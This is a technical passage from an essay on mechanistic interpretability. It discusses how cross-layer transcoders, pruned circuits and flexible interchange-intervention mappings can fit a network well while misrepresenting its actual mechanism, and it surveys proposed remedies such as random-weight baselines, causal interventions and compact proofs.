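An intervention between the layers would reveal the difference. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, so i is 1. If we set e to 0 after the first layer, the network computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. In the CLT, the first-layer features have already written the value of i, so i stays at 1 as long as the second-layer features stay inactive.

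### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to the first layer's output, and set c = 1. Its penalty, leaving out λ, is tanh(1), or 0.76. There are two ways to produce an output of length 1 at the second layer as well:

| Method | Total penalty |
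|---|---|
| Let the same feature write to both layers | tanh(√2) = 0.89 |
| Add a second feature at the second layer | 2 · tanh(1) = 1.52 |

The extra output adds 0.13 to the sparsity penalty, whereas a new feature adds 0.76. When a feature writes to N layers, the length of its concatenated decoder vector grows only with √N. A TopK CLT limits the number of active features, so extra outputs don't count toward its sparsity limit.

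A lookup table usually needs many more features than a step-by-step calculation, but the penalty may not discourage it. The penalty applies to active features, and a large dictionary can hold many that are rarely active. In the Boolean example, the CLT had 32 features per layer and only 16 inputs to memorise. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible for the far more varied inputs of a language model.

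### Indirect evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 small. They trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders under matched conditions, with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had a similar number in every layer.

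One experiment on Gemma 2 2B measured how much features from each layer contributed directly to the most likely next token. The running total grew roughly steadily from layer to layer with per-layer transcoders, whereas nearly all of it came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

This pattern is expected if CLTs skip intermediate steps, but a faithful CLT could produce a similar one. If the network detects a concept in the first layer and later layers only amplify it, a CLT should represent it with one early feature that writes to all of them. The measurement counts all of that feature's output toward the layer where the feature reads its input. The two sets of transcoders for Gemma also came from different research groups, so the comparison may reflect other differences in training.

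Their most detailed case is a passage from the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features working together, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in a list. The verb features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls. Pushing against them changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar push worked on a licence the researchers had invented.

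Lange and colleagues found nothing in the CLT's graph that corresponded to the verb features. Most of the graph's important features connected directly to features in the first two layers that recognise particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. A researcher using the CLT would conclude that Gemma had only memorised the licence, while one using per-layer transcoders would conclude that it applies general knowledge of verb lists, with some memorisation as well.

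The steering results favour the second account, because the verb direction affects Gemma's output on several texts. But nobody knows the true circuit, and per-layer transcoders can also invent structure, as happened with Olah's memorising feature. One reply to the paper was that this CLT might simply have missed one feature. Lange and colleagues answered that the penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss such features, but a single example can't establish that the penalty caused this omission.

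Other researchers have found lookup tables where earlier work had described a more general mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT on GPT-2 and studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had identified neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. The CLT had some broadly similar features, but one affected the prediction only when the first year ended in 11, and another only when it ended in a number from 6 to 14. Goodfire had chosen the features using only the 1711 prompt, which would favour features specific to that year.

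*The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that transcoder graphs of addition contain features for particular combinations of numbers but don't recover the helix-shaped representation of numbers that other researchers had found. It warns that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures even when their outputs match the network's on every prompt.

### Later tests in 2026

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on the GPT-2 result. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and allowed 360 active features per token, which training could distribute freely among the layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 features, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. They attribute both results to the ability of early features to write to later layers without adding to the number of active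 features.

But the number of features peaked at layer 16, among the layers that were hardest to reconstruct. A CLT with the JumpReLU design that Lange and colleagues had used also peaked there. So the heavy concentration of features in GPT-2's first layer didn't recur in this larger model. This is evidence against an extreme collapse into the first layer, though a CLT could still skip steps between other layers.

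Zhuo and colleagues also report a higher replacement score for their design (0.617) than for one that gives every layer the same number of features (0.577), and treat this as a sign of better circuits. Neither this score nor completeness can detect the Boolean shortcut. The CLT in that example reconstructs both layers perfectly, so its error terms are all zero and it would score 1 on both measures.

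The scores can still show that a CLT no longer fits its network. Friedman and Song (*Circuit-Diff*, 2026) edited one fact at a time in Gemma 2 2B, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and kept using a CLT trained on the original model. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. The local replacement model would still match the edited network exactly, because its error terms correct whatever the old CLT gets wrong.

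The graphs still helped Friedman and Song find features that influence the answer. Across 24 edits, they took the features that became active after the edit, ranked them by how much their activity and influence changed, and kept the top 5%. They then fixed these features in the original model at a multiple of their activations, using the multiple and range of layers that worked best for each set. This raised the new answer's score by 9.98. The same number of features, chosen for their overall influence in the graph and tuned in the same way, raised it by 5.90. For suppressing the old answer, the features that the edit turned off worked about as well as the most influential ones.

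### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to CLTs, none of which they had tested systematically. The one they consider most promising is to compute the sparsity penalty by adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be about the same as for using N separate features.

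If the sum stays inside the tanh, however, much of the advantage remains. In the example above, a feature that writes to both layers would have a penalty of tanh(2), or 0.96, well below the 1.52 for two features. This may help explain why one researcher who tried summed lengths in CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how evenly the active features were spread across layers. Summing a separate tanh for each layer would remove the advantage in this example, but the two penalties would then be equal, so training would not favor the true circuit.

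They also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, such as five. This would prevent long jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but it wouldn't fix the Boolean example, where the shortcut only reaches the next layer. Penalising an uneven distribution of features across layers could make a CLT learn spurious features for layers that do very little. Another proposal is to reward features that track the activity of the network's own neurons. This has a similar aim to Olah's Jacobian penalty for single-layer transcoders, since both use information about the layer beyond its outputs.

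Until training improves, researchers can test a suspicious graph on the original network. If a CLT has one feature writing to layers 5 and 10, they can block layer 10 from reading what layer 5 wrote while leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged. The behaviour should persist if the two layers support the same concept independently, and fail if layer 10 depends on an intermediate result from layer 5. In the Boolean network, cutting the corresponding connection breaks the calculation, even though the connection is missing from the CLT's graph.

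## Circuits cut from the network that fit equally well

A transcoder's features may not match anything in the network. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a subset of the network's own parts, called a circuit, and disabling the rest. But the network does not normally run with most of its parts disabled, and many different circuits can pass the same tests, so a circuit may be a less safe surrogate than it seems, even though it uses the network's own weights.

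### How researchers find a circuit

To look for a circuit, researchers usually treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge joins two nodes if the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must predict D. They find the circuit with an automated method called ACDC:

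1. Run the network on the prompt and on a corrupted copy, in which random words replace the second "A B C".
2. Choose an edge and make it carry its value from the corrupted run.
3. If this changes the network's output by less than a set threshold, leave the edge corrupted. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the other edges. Those that still carry their original values form the circuit.

A circuit is sufficient if the network still gives the right answer when only the circuit's edges carry original values. It is necessary if corrupting those edges alone ruins performance. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the circuits contained an average of 2.8% of the model's about 80,600 edges and recovered at least 80% of its accuracy. Corrupting only the circuits' edges reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero.

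The sufficiency score depends on what else the researcher leaves intact. Many studies keep all outgoing edges from a circuit's nodes, including edges the search had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

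They then tried to read each circuit as a sequence of logic gates, where every neuron's activation had to stand for 0 or 1 consistently with the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, about 45,500 in total.

Another of their XOR networks shows how one circuit can have several readings. Two of its first-layer neurons each have three levels of activation, but a gate has only two values, so the reader has to choose a threshold:

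| Inputs | Activation | Threshold below the middle level | Threshold above the middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one is 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

The lower threshold makes the neuron a NAND gate, which is true unless both inputs are 1. The higher threshold makes it a NOR gate, which is true only when both are 0. XOR is true when NAND is true and NOR is false, so either neuron can be the NAND gate if the other is the NOR gate. Together with the choices for later neurons, this gives the circuit 24 readings.

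Some of this variety comes from describing a neuron with three output levels as a two-valued gate. A description such as "this neuron's output falls as more inputs are 1" would fit both readings, but it wouldn't explain why 85 different circuits work. Some of these circuits may differ only by a connection that has little effect, though in a similar XOR network many of the perfect circuits were not subsets of one another.

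As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues left out the largest circuits. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

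### Copying a value from one run into another

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. The standard test is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from the network's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base). The algorithm predicts the resulting output.

Suppose the proposed algorithm for XOR has two intermediate variables:

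- P = A or B
- Q = A and B
- output = P and not Q

For the base input (1, 1), P and Q are both 1, so the output is 0. For the source input (0, 1), Q is 0. Copying this value of Q into the base run changes the algorithm's output to 1. To test the network, a researcher copies the activations of the neurons thought to hold Q from the run on (0, 1) into the run on (1, 1) and checks whether the network also outputs 1.

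Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs for each variable. If the network and the algorithm agree under every intervention the mapping covers, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that correctly predicts the effects of those interventions.

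This is a much stricter test than matching outputs, but it still didn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on their first XOR network and found 159 perfectly accurate ways to assign the variables to neurons, including some for each algorithm. In the other network, only four of the 56 formulas they tested for XOR passed. Fewer than 2% of the networks of different sizes had exactly one valid assignment.

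### Testing circuits on more inputs

Two circuits that agree on the four XOR inputs may still differ on others, such as (0.1, 0.9) or (0, 10). Tests on such inputs have had limited success in telling circuits apart in small XOR networks. In a network trained on noisy inputs, the two best circuits both followed the full network closely, and neither noise nor much larger inputs clearly distinguished them.

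In a network trained without noise, the circuits differed more, but which one matched the full network better depended on the test. One was closer on noisy inputs, and another was closer on inputs far from the training data. Some circuits computed XOR more accurately than the full network under noise, so they must differ from it.

### Readable circuits that work differently

Researchers have tried to make circuits easier to read by training transformers in which most weights are zero. They then prune each model for a narrow task, using an optimiser to choose which parts to keep. A replication confirmed that this usually produces smaller circuits than pruning an ordinary model, and that people can understand them. It also found that the circuits misrepresent the models they come from in several ways.

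One task was to complete sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In the original model, an attention head attends from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still works because the optimiser kept only parts that respond strongly to names, so the other words contribute almost nothing. A researcher studying the pruned circuit would miss how the original head selects the name.

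Pruning can also produce behaviour that the original model doesn't have. When the optimiser was set to make the model answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, it found a circuit of about 30 parts that was over 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed about 10 parts. Choosing which parts to keep is therefore a form of training, and a circuit's success doesn't show that the original model performs the task in the same way, or at all.

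Another task used sentences with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first. The names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's. The original model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they matched, so it couldn't have relied on the second name alone. But many of the pruned circuits assigned almost no probability to the correct pronoun when the genders matched. Which rule a circuit followed depended on the random seed used for pruning.

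The network's normalisation steps are partly responsible. Removing most parts of the network makes the final activation smaller, so normalisation amplifies the remaining contributions. Fixing the normalisation factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. This improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, but not against training models with sparse weights. One proposed improvement is to remove many different random combinations of the supposedly irrelevant parts, or the most damaging combinations an adversary can find. This makes it harder for a circuit to depend on one particular set of removals.

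### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't test every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for them in GPT-2, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched for another, adding a penalty for reusing edges from the first.

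The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the network's edges, and shared only 96. Both ranked the right name higher every time, even with all other edges set to zero. As Chen and colleagues found more circuits, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid realisations of a behaviour.

It is less clear that the intact network uses both circuits. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Either the second circuit depends heavily on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the network is also disabled. The pronoun results are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because the optimiser chose these edges to work alone.

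Circuits with different edges can also share the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. Even two circuits found with words from the same frequency range in Pythia-1.4B shared only about 38% of their combined edges. This might suggest that the model copies rare and common words differently.

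Further tests pointed to a single computation. Edges found for only one frequency range helped almost as much with words from the other ranges. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also worked between rare and common words. The same methods did detect a difference in small transformers trained to copy in some cases and answer from memory in others, so they can distinguish separate mechanisms.

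*Explanation Multiplicity* measures how conclusions change with reasonable choices of method. According to the paper, the strongest objection to this design is that a search may pick just one of many equivalent circuits, in which case a changed conclusion may reflect only which circuit the search picked. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence is high.

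### A mapping for almost any algorithm

The interchange tests on XOR assigned variables to groups of neurons. But networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers also use a mapping that recodes a whole layer's activation. They swap the part that is supposed to hold the variable, then convert the result back. The usual method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the layer that makes the swaps work as well as possible.

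Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task passes the test on almost any network that performs it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer
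- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer
- the network performs the task correctly

Under the second assumption, no two inputs produce the same activation. The mapping can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and store it in one coordinate. After a swap, the reverse mapping produces an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

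An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how a mapping can supply a step that a circuit lacks. The task is to answer yes if two pairs of objects both match or both differ. A natural algorithm computes x, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and y, which is 1 if the second pair matches, then answers yes if x = y. A circuit could instead store x and the final answer z, computing z from all four objects in a single step. It never stores y, but y is 1 exactly when x and z are equal, so a mapping can recode (x, z) as (x, y).

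Suppose the base has x = 0 and y = 1, so z = 0, and the source has y = 1 and z = 1. Copying z directly would change the answer to 1. Copying y through the mapping leaves the pair at (0, 1), which converts back to z = 0, as the algorithm predicts. The circuit passes every such test, even though the mapping compares x with y.

Sutter and colleagues found that flexible mappings can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm that checks the order of two names in a sentence and then chooses one. With a nonlinear mapping, models with random weights reached perfect interchange accuracy, although they couldn't do the task. The proof doesn't cover these models because it assumes that the network performs the task.

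Not every attempt succeeded. On the task with two pairs, an algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear mapping wasn't flexible enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but training may not find it.

### What a restricted mapping provides

Restricting the mapping to rotations rules out the trick in the example, because y isn't a weighted sum of x and z. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a sufficiently flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start of training. So a high score with a linear mapping is better evidence about what the model has learned.

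A good fit from a linear mapping isn't conclusive, since linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that they can partly learn the task themselves. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a proposed variable. A linear mapping more flexible than a rotation could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

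Allowing only linear mappings can also lead researchers to miss a variable that the network represents. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. A researcher using only linear mappings might wrongly conclude that these networks don't represent position.

The restriction to linear mappings therefore needs a justification. One is that later layers can easily read information stored along a direction. Geiger and colleagues offer a more general justification: a mapping based on how the network works should also predict its behaviour on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from training. Testing on new inputs is a practical way to compare mappings without assuming that the right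 one is linear.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may implement an algorithm under a complicated mapping, because the mapping still lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every such algorithm is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after further training, and a mapping that works only on the inputs used to fit it doesn't help them predict this.

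Several explanations can also be true at once if they describe the network at different levels of detail. One might say that a network compares two pairs of objects, and another might list the neurons that do it. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose. Two of their explanations conflict if they name different intermediate gates or put the same gates in different places. They also doubt that simplicity can decide between conflicting explanations, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one extra neuron.

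Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without choosing a single one. They change parts of each network that seem irrelevant to the task, then check whether the two networks' internal representations differ more than those of altered versions of the same network. They tested this on 600 transformers built with six known algorithms for detecting whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. Different sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with counting algorithms.

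The method could let researchers study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But for language models, it relies on previously identified circuits to decide which parts are irrelevant, so a mistake in a circuit could affect the comparison.

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. On this view, having several circuits is harmless if they all give the same answer to the user's question. But one pronoun circuit predicts that the model will choose the right pronoun when both names have the same gender, and another predicts that it won't, so a user who wants to know what the model will do still has to choose between them.

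## What has to be added to good fit

When two pronoun circuits fit equally well but work differently, their fit can't show which of them describes the model. The inference from a surrogate to a network therefore needs another premise, which people usually leave unstated:

1. The surrogate fits the network.
2. The surrogate works by steps M.
3. Among the surrogates considered, only one that works by the network's steps would fit this well.
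4. So the network works by steps M.

The third line makes the argument valid. Most proposals for making such inferences safer either try to establish that premise or give reasons why it isn't needed.

### The missing premise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the premise more precise. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon's brain responding to photographs of people.) The paper treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate chosen for a task, which is defined by the questions the surrogate has to answer, the set of surrogates allowed, and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed surrogate has the lowest error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

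A researcher can make a task identifiable by asking more questions, for instance about the effects of interventions, or by allowing fewer surrogates. The second option is easier but riskier. If only polynomials in n are allowed, n(n+1)/2 is the only surrogate that reproduces the sums from the loop in the opening example. This makes the task identifiable, but the answer is wrong because the restriction excluded the loop that produced the sums. The paper therefore recommends reporting such restrictions as assumptions rather than findings.

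It also recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level. If the method finds an equally good explanation in the random copies, the original finding is worth little. If it doesn't, that rules out one kind of false discovery but not other rival mechanisms.

Another option is to choose among well-fitting explanations by their other merits. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case where two research teams explained the same model by mechanisms that can't both be right, and proposes preferring explanations that are simple, hard to adjust after the fact, and successful on new data. This helps when one explanation is clearly better, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has an example in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so simplicity gives no reason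 to prefer either one.

### Matching the network after every step

Olah argues that single-layer transcoders have limited room to diverge from the network because each one has to reproduce the network's true activations after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, if two sorting algorithms had to hold the same list in memory after every operation, they would probably be the same algorithm.

Selection sort, for example, repeatedly swaps the smallest remaining number into place, while bubble sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 and then into 1, 2, 3. But selection sort puts 3, 2, 1 in order with one swap, while bubble sort goes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 first. Comparing the lists after every swap therefore distinguishes the algorithms if the test includes an input on which their swaps differ.

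A surrogate can match the network's state after each step without carrying out the step in the same way. An entire MLP layer counts as one step here, even though it may contain thousands of neurons. Olah's own counterexample is a transcoder that memorised a repeated input, so it gives the right output for that input by a different calculation from the network's.

A surrogate can also produce the right states without computing each one from the one before. Suppose a table lists every starting order of three numbers and the intermediate lists that bubble sort would produce from it. This table matches bubble sort after every swap without comparing any numbers. Similarly, the cross-layer transcoder for the Boolean network wrote the second layer's output directly from the first layer's input.

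Olah's argument is strongest for surrogates that compute each layer's output only from that layer's input. For these surrogates, it divides one large question about mechanism into a smaller question for each layer. Real transcoders match the activations only approximately, so they can still miss steps that account for little of the variance.

### Whether prediction on new inputs is enough

The Boolean example led to an exchange about why the steps matter. A reader thought faithfulness is really about behaviour on new kinds of input, and asked the researchers who built the example to find inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the network give different outputs. The reader suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1.

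This is easy to do with a simple lookup table for the same function. The table adds up four features, one for each combination of signs in

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

The table agrees with the network on all 16 original inputs. For a = 0.5, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both return 0.5. But for a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the network returns 1 and the table returns 0. The network's first layer sets the failed comparison of c and d to zero, whereas the table subtracts its full threshold of 3 whether or not c and d differ. Here the different steps produce different behaviour, but only on some of the new inputs.

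One of the researchers agreed that a faithful surrogate should behave like the network on other data, but said faithfulness requires more. Two circuits might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. Their outputs would match on every input, yet an account of how one works would be wrong about the other. The reader didn't want to argue about the definition, and cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs.

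The reader's position is reasonable for someone who will only use the network as it is. If a surrogate agrees with the network on every input, it makes no difference to that person whether the two take the same steps. But researchers also edit networks, remove parts of them and train them further. Two procedures with identical outputs can respond differently to such changes, as the loop and the formula did when 10 was added partway through.

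Even someone who cares only about outputs can't test every input, and one reason to learn the mechanism is to predict behaviour in situations nobody thought to test. A proposed mechanism becomes more credible if its predictions match the network's outputs on a sample of new inputs, and a mismatch can refute it, but testing a sample can't replace knowing the steps the network carries out.

### Explanatory faithfulness

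In their earlier paper on the philosophy of interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine matching every step with specifying the inputs. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to a network over a data distribution D to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer closely match the network's activations on inputs from D. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs.

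Under this definition, faithfulness comes in degrees and is relative to a stated set of inputs. The researcher also has to choose how to measure closeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this choice depends on the purpose, since a safety guarantee may require more precision than a rough method of steering the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the step from close matching to mechanism with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. The usual argument is that successful scientific theories must be roughly true, because otherwise their accurate new predictions would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this to an explanation that predicts a network's activations at every layer. They think it would be a remarkable coincidence for that explanation to be wrong about the mechanism if the activations also meet Harding's three conditions for representing something.

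The Boolean network shows that the definition alone isn't enough, because its cross-layer transcoder matches both layers exactly but is wrong about how the network gets its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that an explanation's causal structure should match the network's at every stage. That requirement would exclude this transcoder, but comparing activations doesn't test causal structure.

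The transcoder's close fit is expected, because training searched through many possible sets of features for one that would fit. The "no miracles" argument is more persuasive when an explanation predicts the results of experiments that weren't used in the fitting, such as swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Guarantees that cover every input

For some models, researchers can prove results that hold for every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* covers methods that compress a model without changing its behaviour. The smaller model gives the same outputs as the original but may compute them in different steps. The survey also notes that models with nearly the same accuracy often rely on different features or structures.

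Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied guarantees about accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of sequences on average. The networks attended more to larger numbers and copied the number they attended to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied its attention weight by about 3.4.

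Gross and colleagues then wrote computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy over all 16.8 million sequences is at least a certain value. The table gives averages for three of them:

| Method of proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Split the network into separate paths and check each one | 95.3% | 34 million |
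| Use more of the mechanism to shorten the checks | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first method gives the best guarantee, and it treats the network as a black box. A strong guarantee by itself is therefore not evidence that anyone knows how the network works.

A strong guarantee from a short proof is better evidence than good fit alone. A short proof uses a simplified description of the network and assumes that everything the description leaves out does as much harm as possible. A badly wrong description leaves out a lot, so the guarantee is weak. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing the proofs and found suggestive evidence that more faithful descriptions give better guarantees for proofs of a given length.

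However, a weak guarantee doesn't show that the description is wrong. Small errors in different parts of a network may partly cancel, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine must use the worst case. The guarantee also depends on the mathematical technique. Leaving out one method of bounding the errors lowered it from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider these proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, but note that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

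### Measures that don't use the structure

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, give a general reason why higher scores alone can't justify claims about mechanism. They discuss scientists who train a model to predict a natural phenomenon and then treat an explanation of the model as an account of the phenomenon. The scientists check whether the model's predictions match the outcomes (reliability) and whether the explanation describes the model correctly (faithfulness).

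Neither check uses the structure of the phenomenon as an input, so two models could get perfect scores on both even if only one works the way the phenomenon does. No combination of the scores could identify the right model. A scientist who happened to have that model would believe something true about the phenomenon, but only by luck, since the other model would have scored just as well.

One of their cases concerns models that detect an infection from chest X-rays. Suppose that in every hospital, the sick patients are positioned differently from the healthy ones. A model that relies on position will make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease, and testing it in more hospitals won't expose the problem. One sick patient positioned like a healthy one would expose it, but somebody has to create that case deliberately.

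The argument also applies to surrogates, with the trained network in place of the phenomenon and the surrogate in place of the scientists' model. It applies in full to surrogates fitted only to outputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example with two small noisy networks. One has units that feed back into each other, and the other is a simple chain. When researchers set the input and read the output after a fixed delay, the two networks have identical statistics, so no number of trials can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four trials.

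The argument applies only partly to surrogates fitted to activations. Comparing intermediate values uses some of the network's structure, but not the information about which values cause which. The cross-layer transcoder represented these causal relations incorrectly.

The argument doesn't apply to interventions on the network, because the results of those interventions depend on the network's causal structure. An interchange intervention can create the equivalent of the sick patient in a healthy position by changing one internal variable without changing the others. Oh and Jin accept that interventions on a phenomenon can supply the missing evidence. Such interventions are often difficult or impossible in nature, but anyone with a network's weights can read and change every value in it.

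An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops them singing at once, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, so the loss of song doesn't reveal what the silenced region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a component supposedly performs, then predicting which later values should change and how, and which should stay the same.

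Oh and Jin raise another difficulty that also applies to networks. Even if a model's parts and connections match those of the phenomenon, each part may work differently from its counterpart. For example, interventions might confirm that a network computes "A or B" and "A and B" before combining them, but leave open how it computes each one. For a network, the questions about how each part works do eventually end, because researchers already know every weight and operation. But people can't use a full list of these as an explanation, so a mechanistic claim should specify the level of detail it covers.

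### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce a behaviour, from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that does produce it. Oh and Jin conclude that reliability and faithfulness can't establish a how-actually explanation.

A well-fitting surrogate provides a how-possibly explanation of a network. It shows that steps M are enough to produce the observed values on the tested inputs. This usefully turns a vague question about how the network works into a specific hypothesis. The formula n(n+1)/2 is a good how-possibly explanation of the summing program, but changing the running total shows that it isn't the how-actually explanation.

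Oh and Jin add that even a how-possibly explanation needs some outside support, such as existing theory or a way to test it, before it is worth investigating. This requirement is easier to meet for networks, because a researcher can check whether the network has a component that could hold each intermediate value and whether information can travel between those components in the right order. If so, interventions can test the hypothesis.

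### When the surrogate lacks a mechanism

A feature's presence in a surrogate is much more informative than its absence, because it gives researchers something specific to look for in the network. A surrogate may lack a feature that the network uses if the surrogate is linear and the step is nonlinear, if a sparsity penalty removed an intermediate step, as in the Boolean example, or if the training run missed a feature that another run might have found.

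Even with direct tests on the network, claims of absence are harder to establish than claims of presence. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues measured this difference by copying the outputs of selected attention heads from one prompt into another and checking whether the model switched to the first prompt's answer. A researcher can show that some small set of heads can carry the answer in more than 90% of cases by finding one set that works, but showing that no smaller set can do it requires testing every smaller set.

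Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Ruling out all the sets of three would take far more, because a model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs but about 6.3 million sets of three. These results cover only attention heads and one threshold for success, so they don't rule out an important role for the MLP layers.

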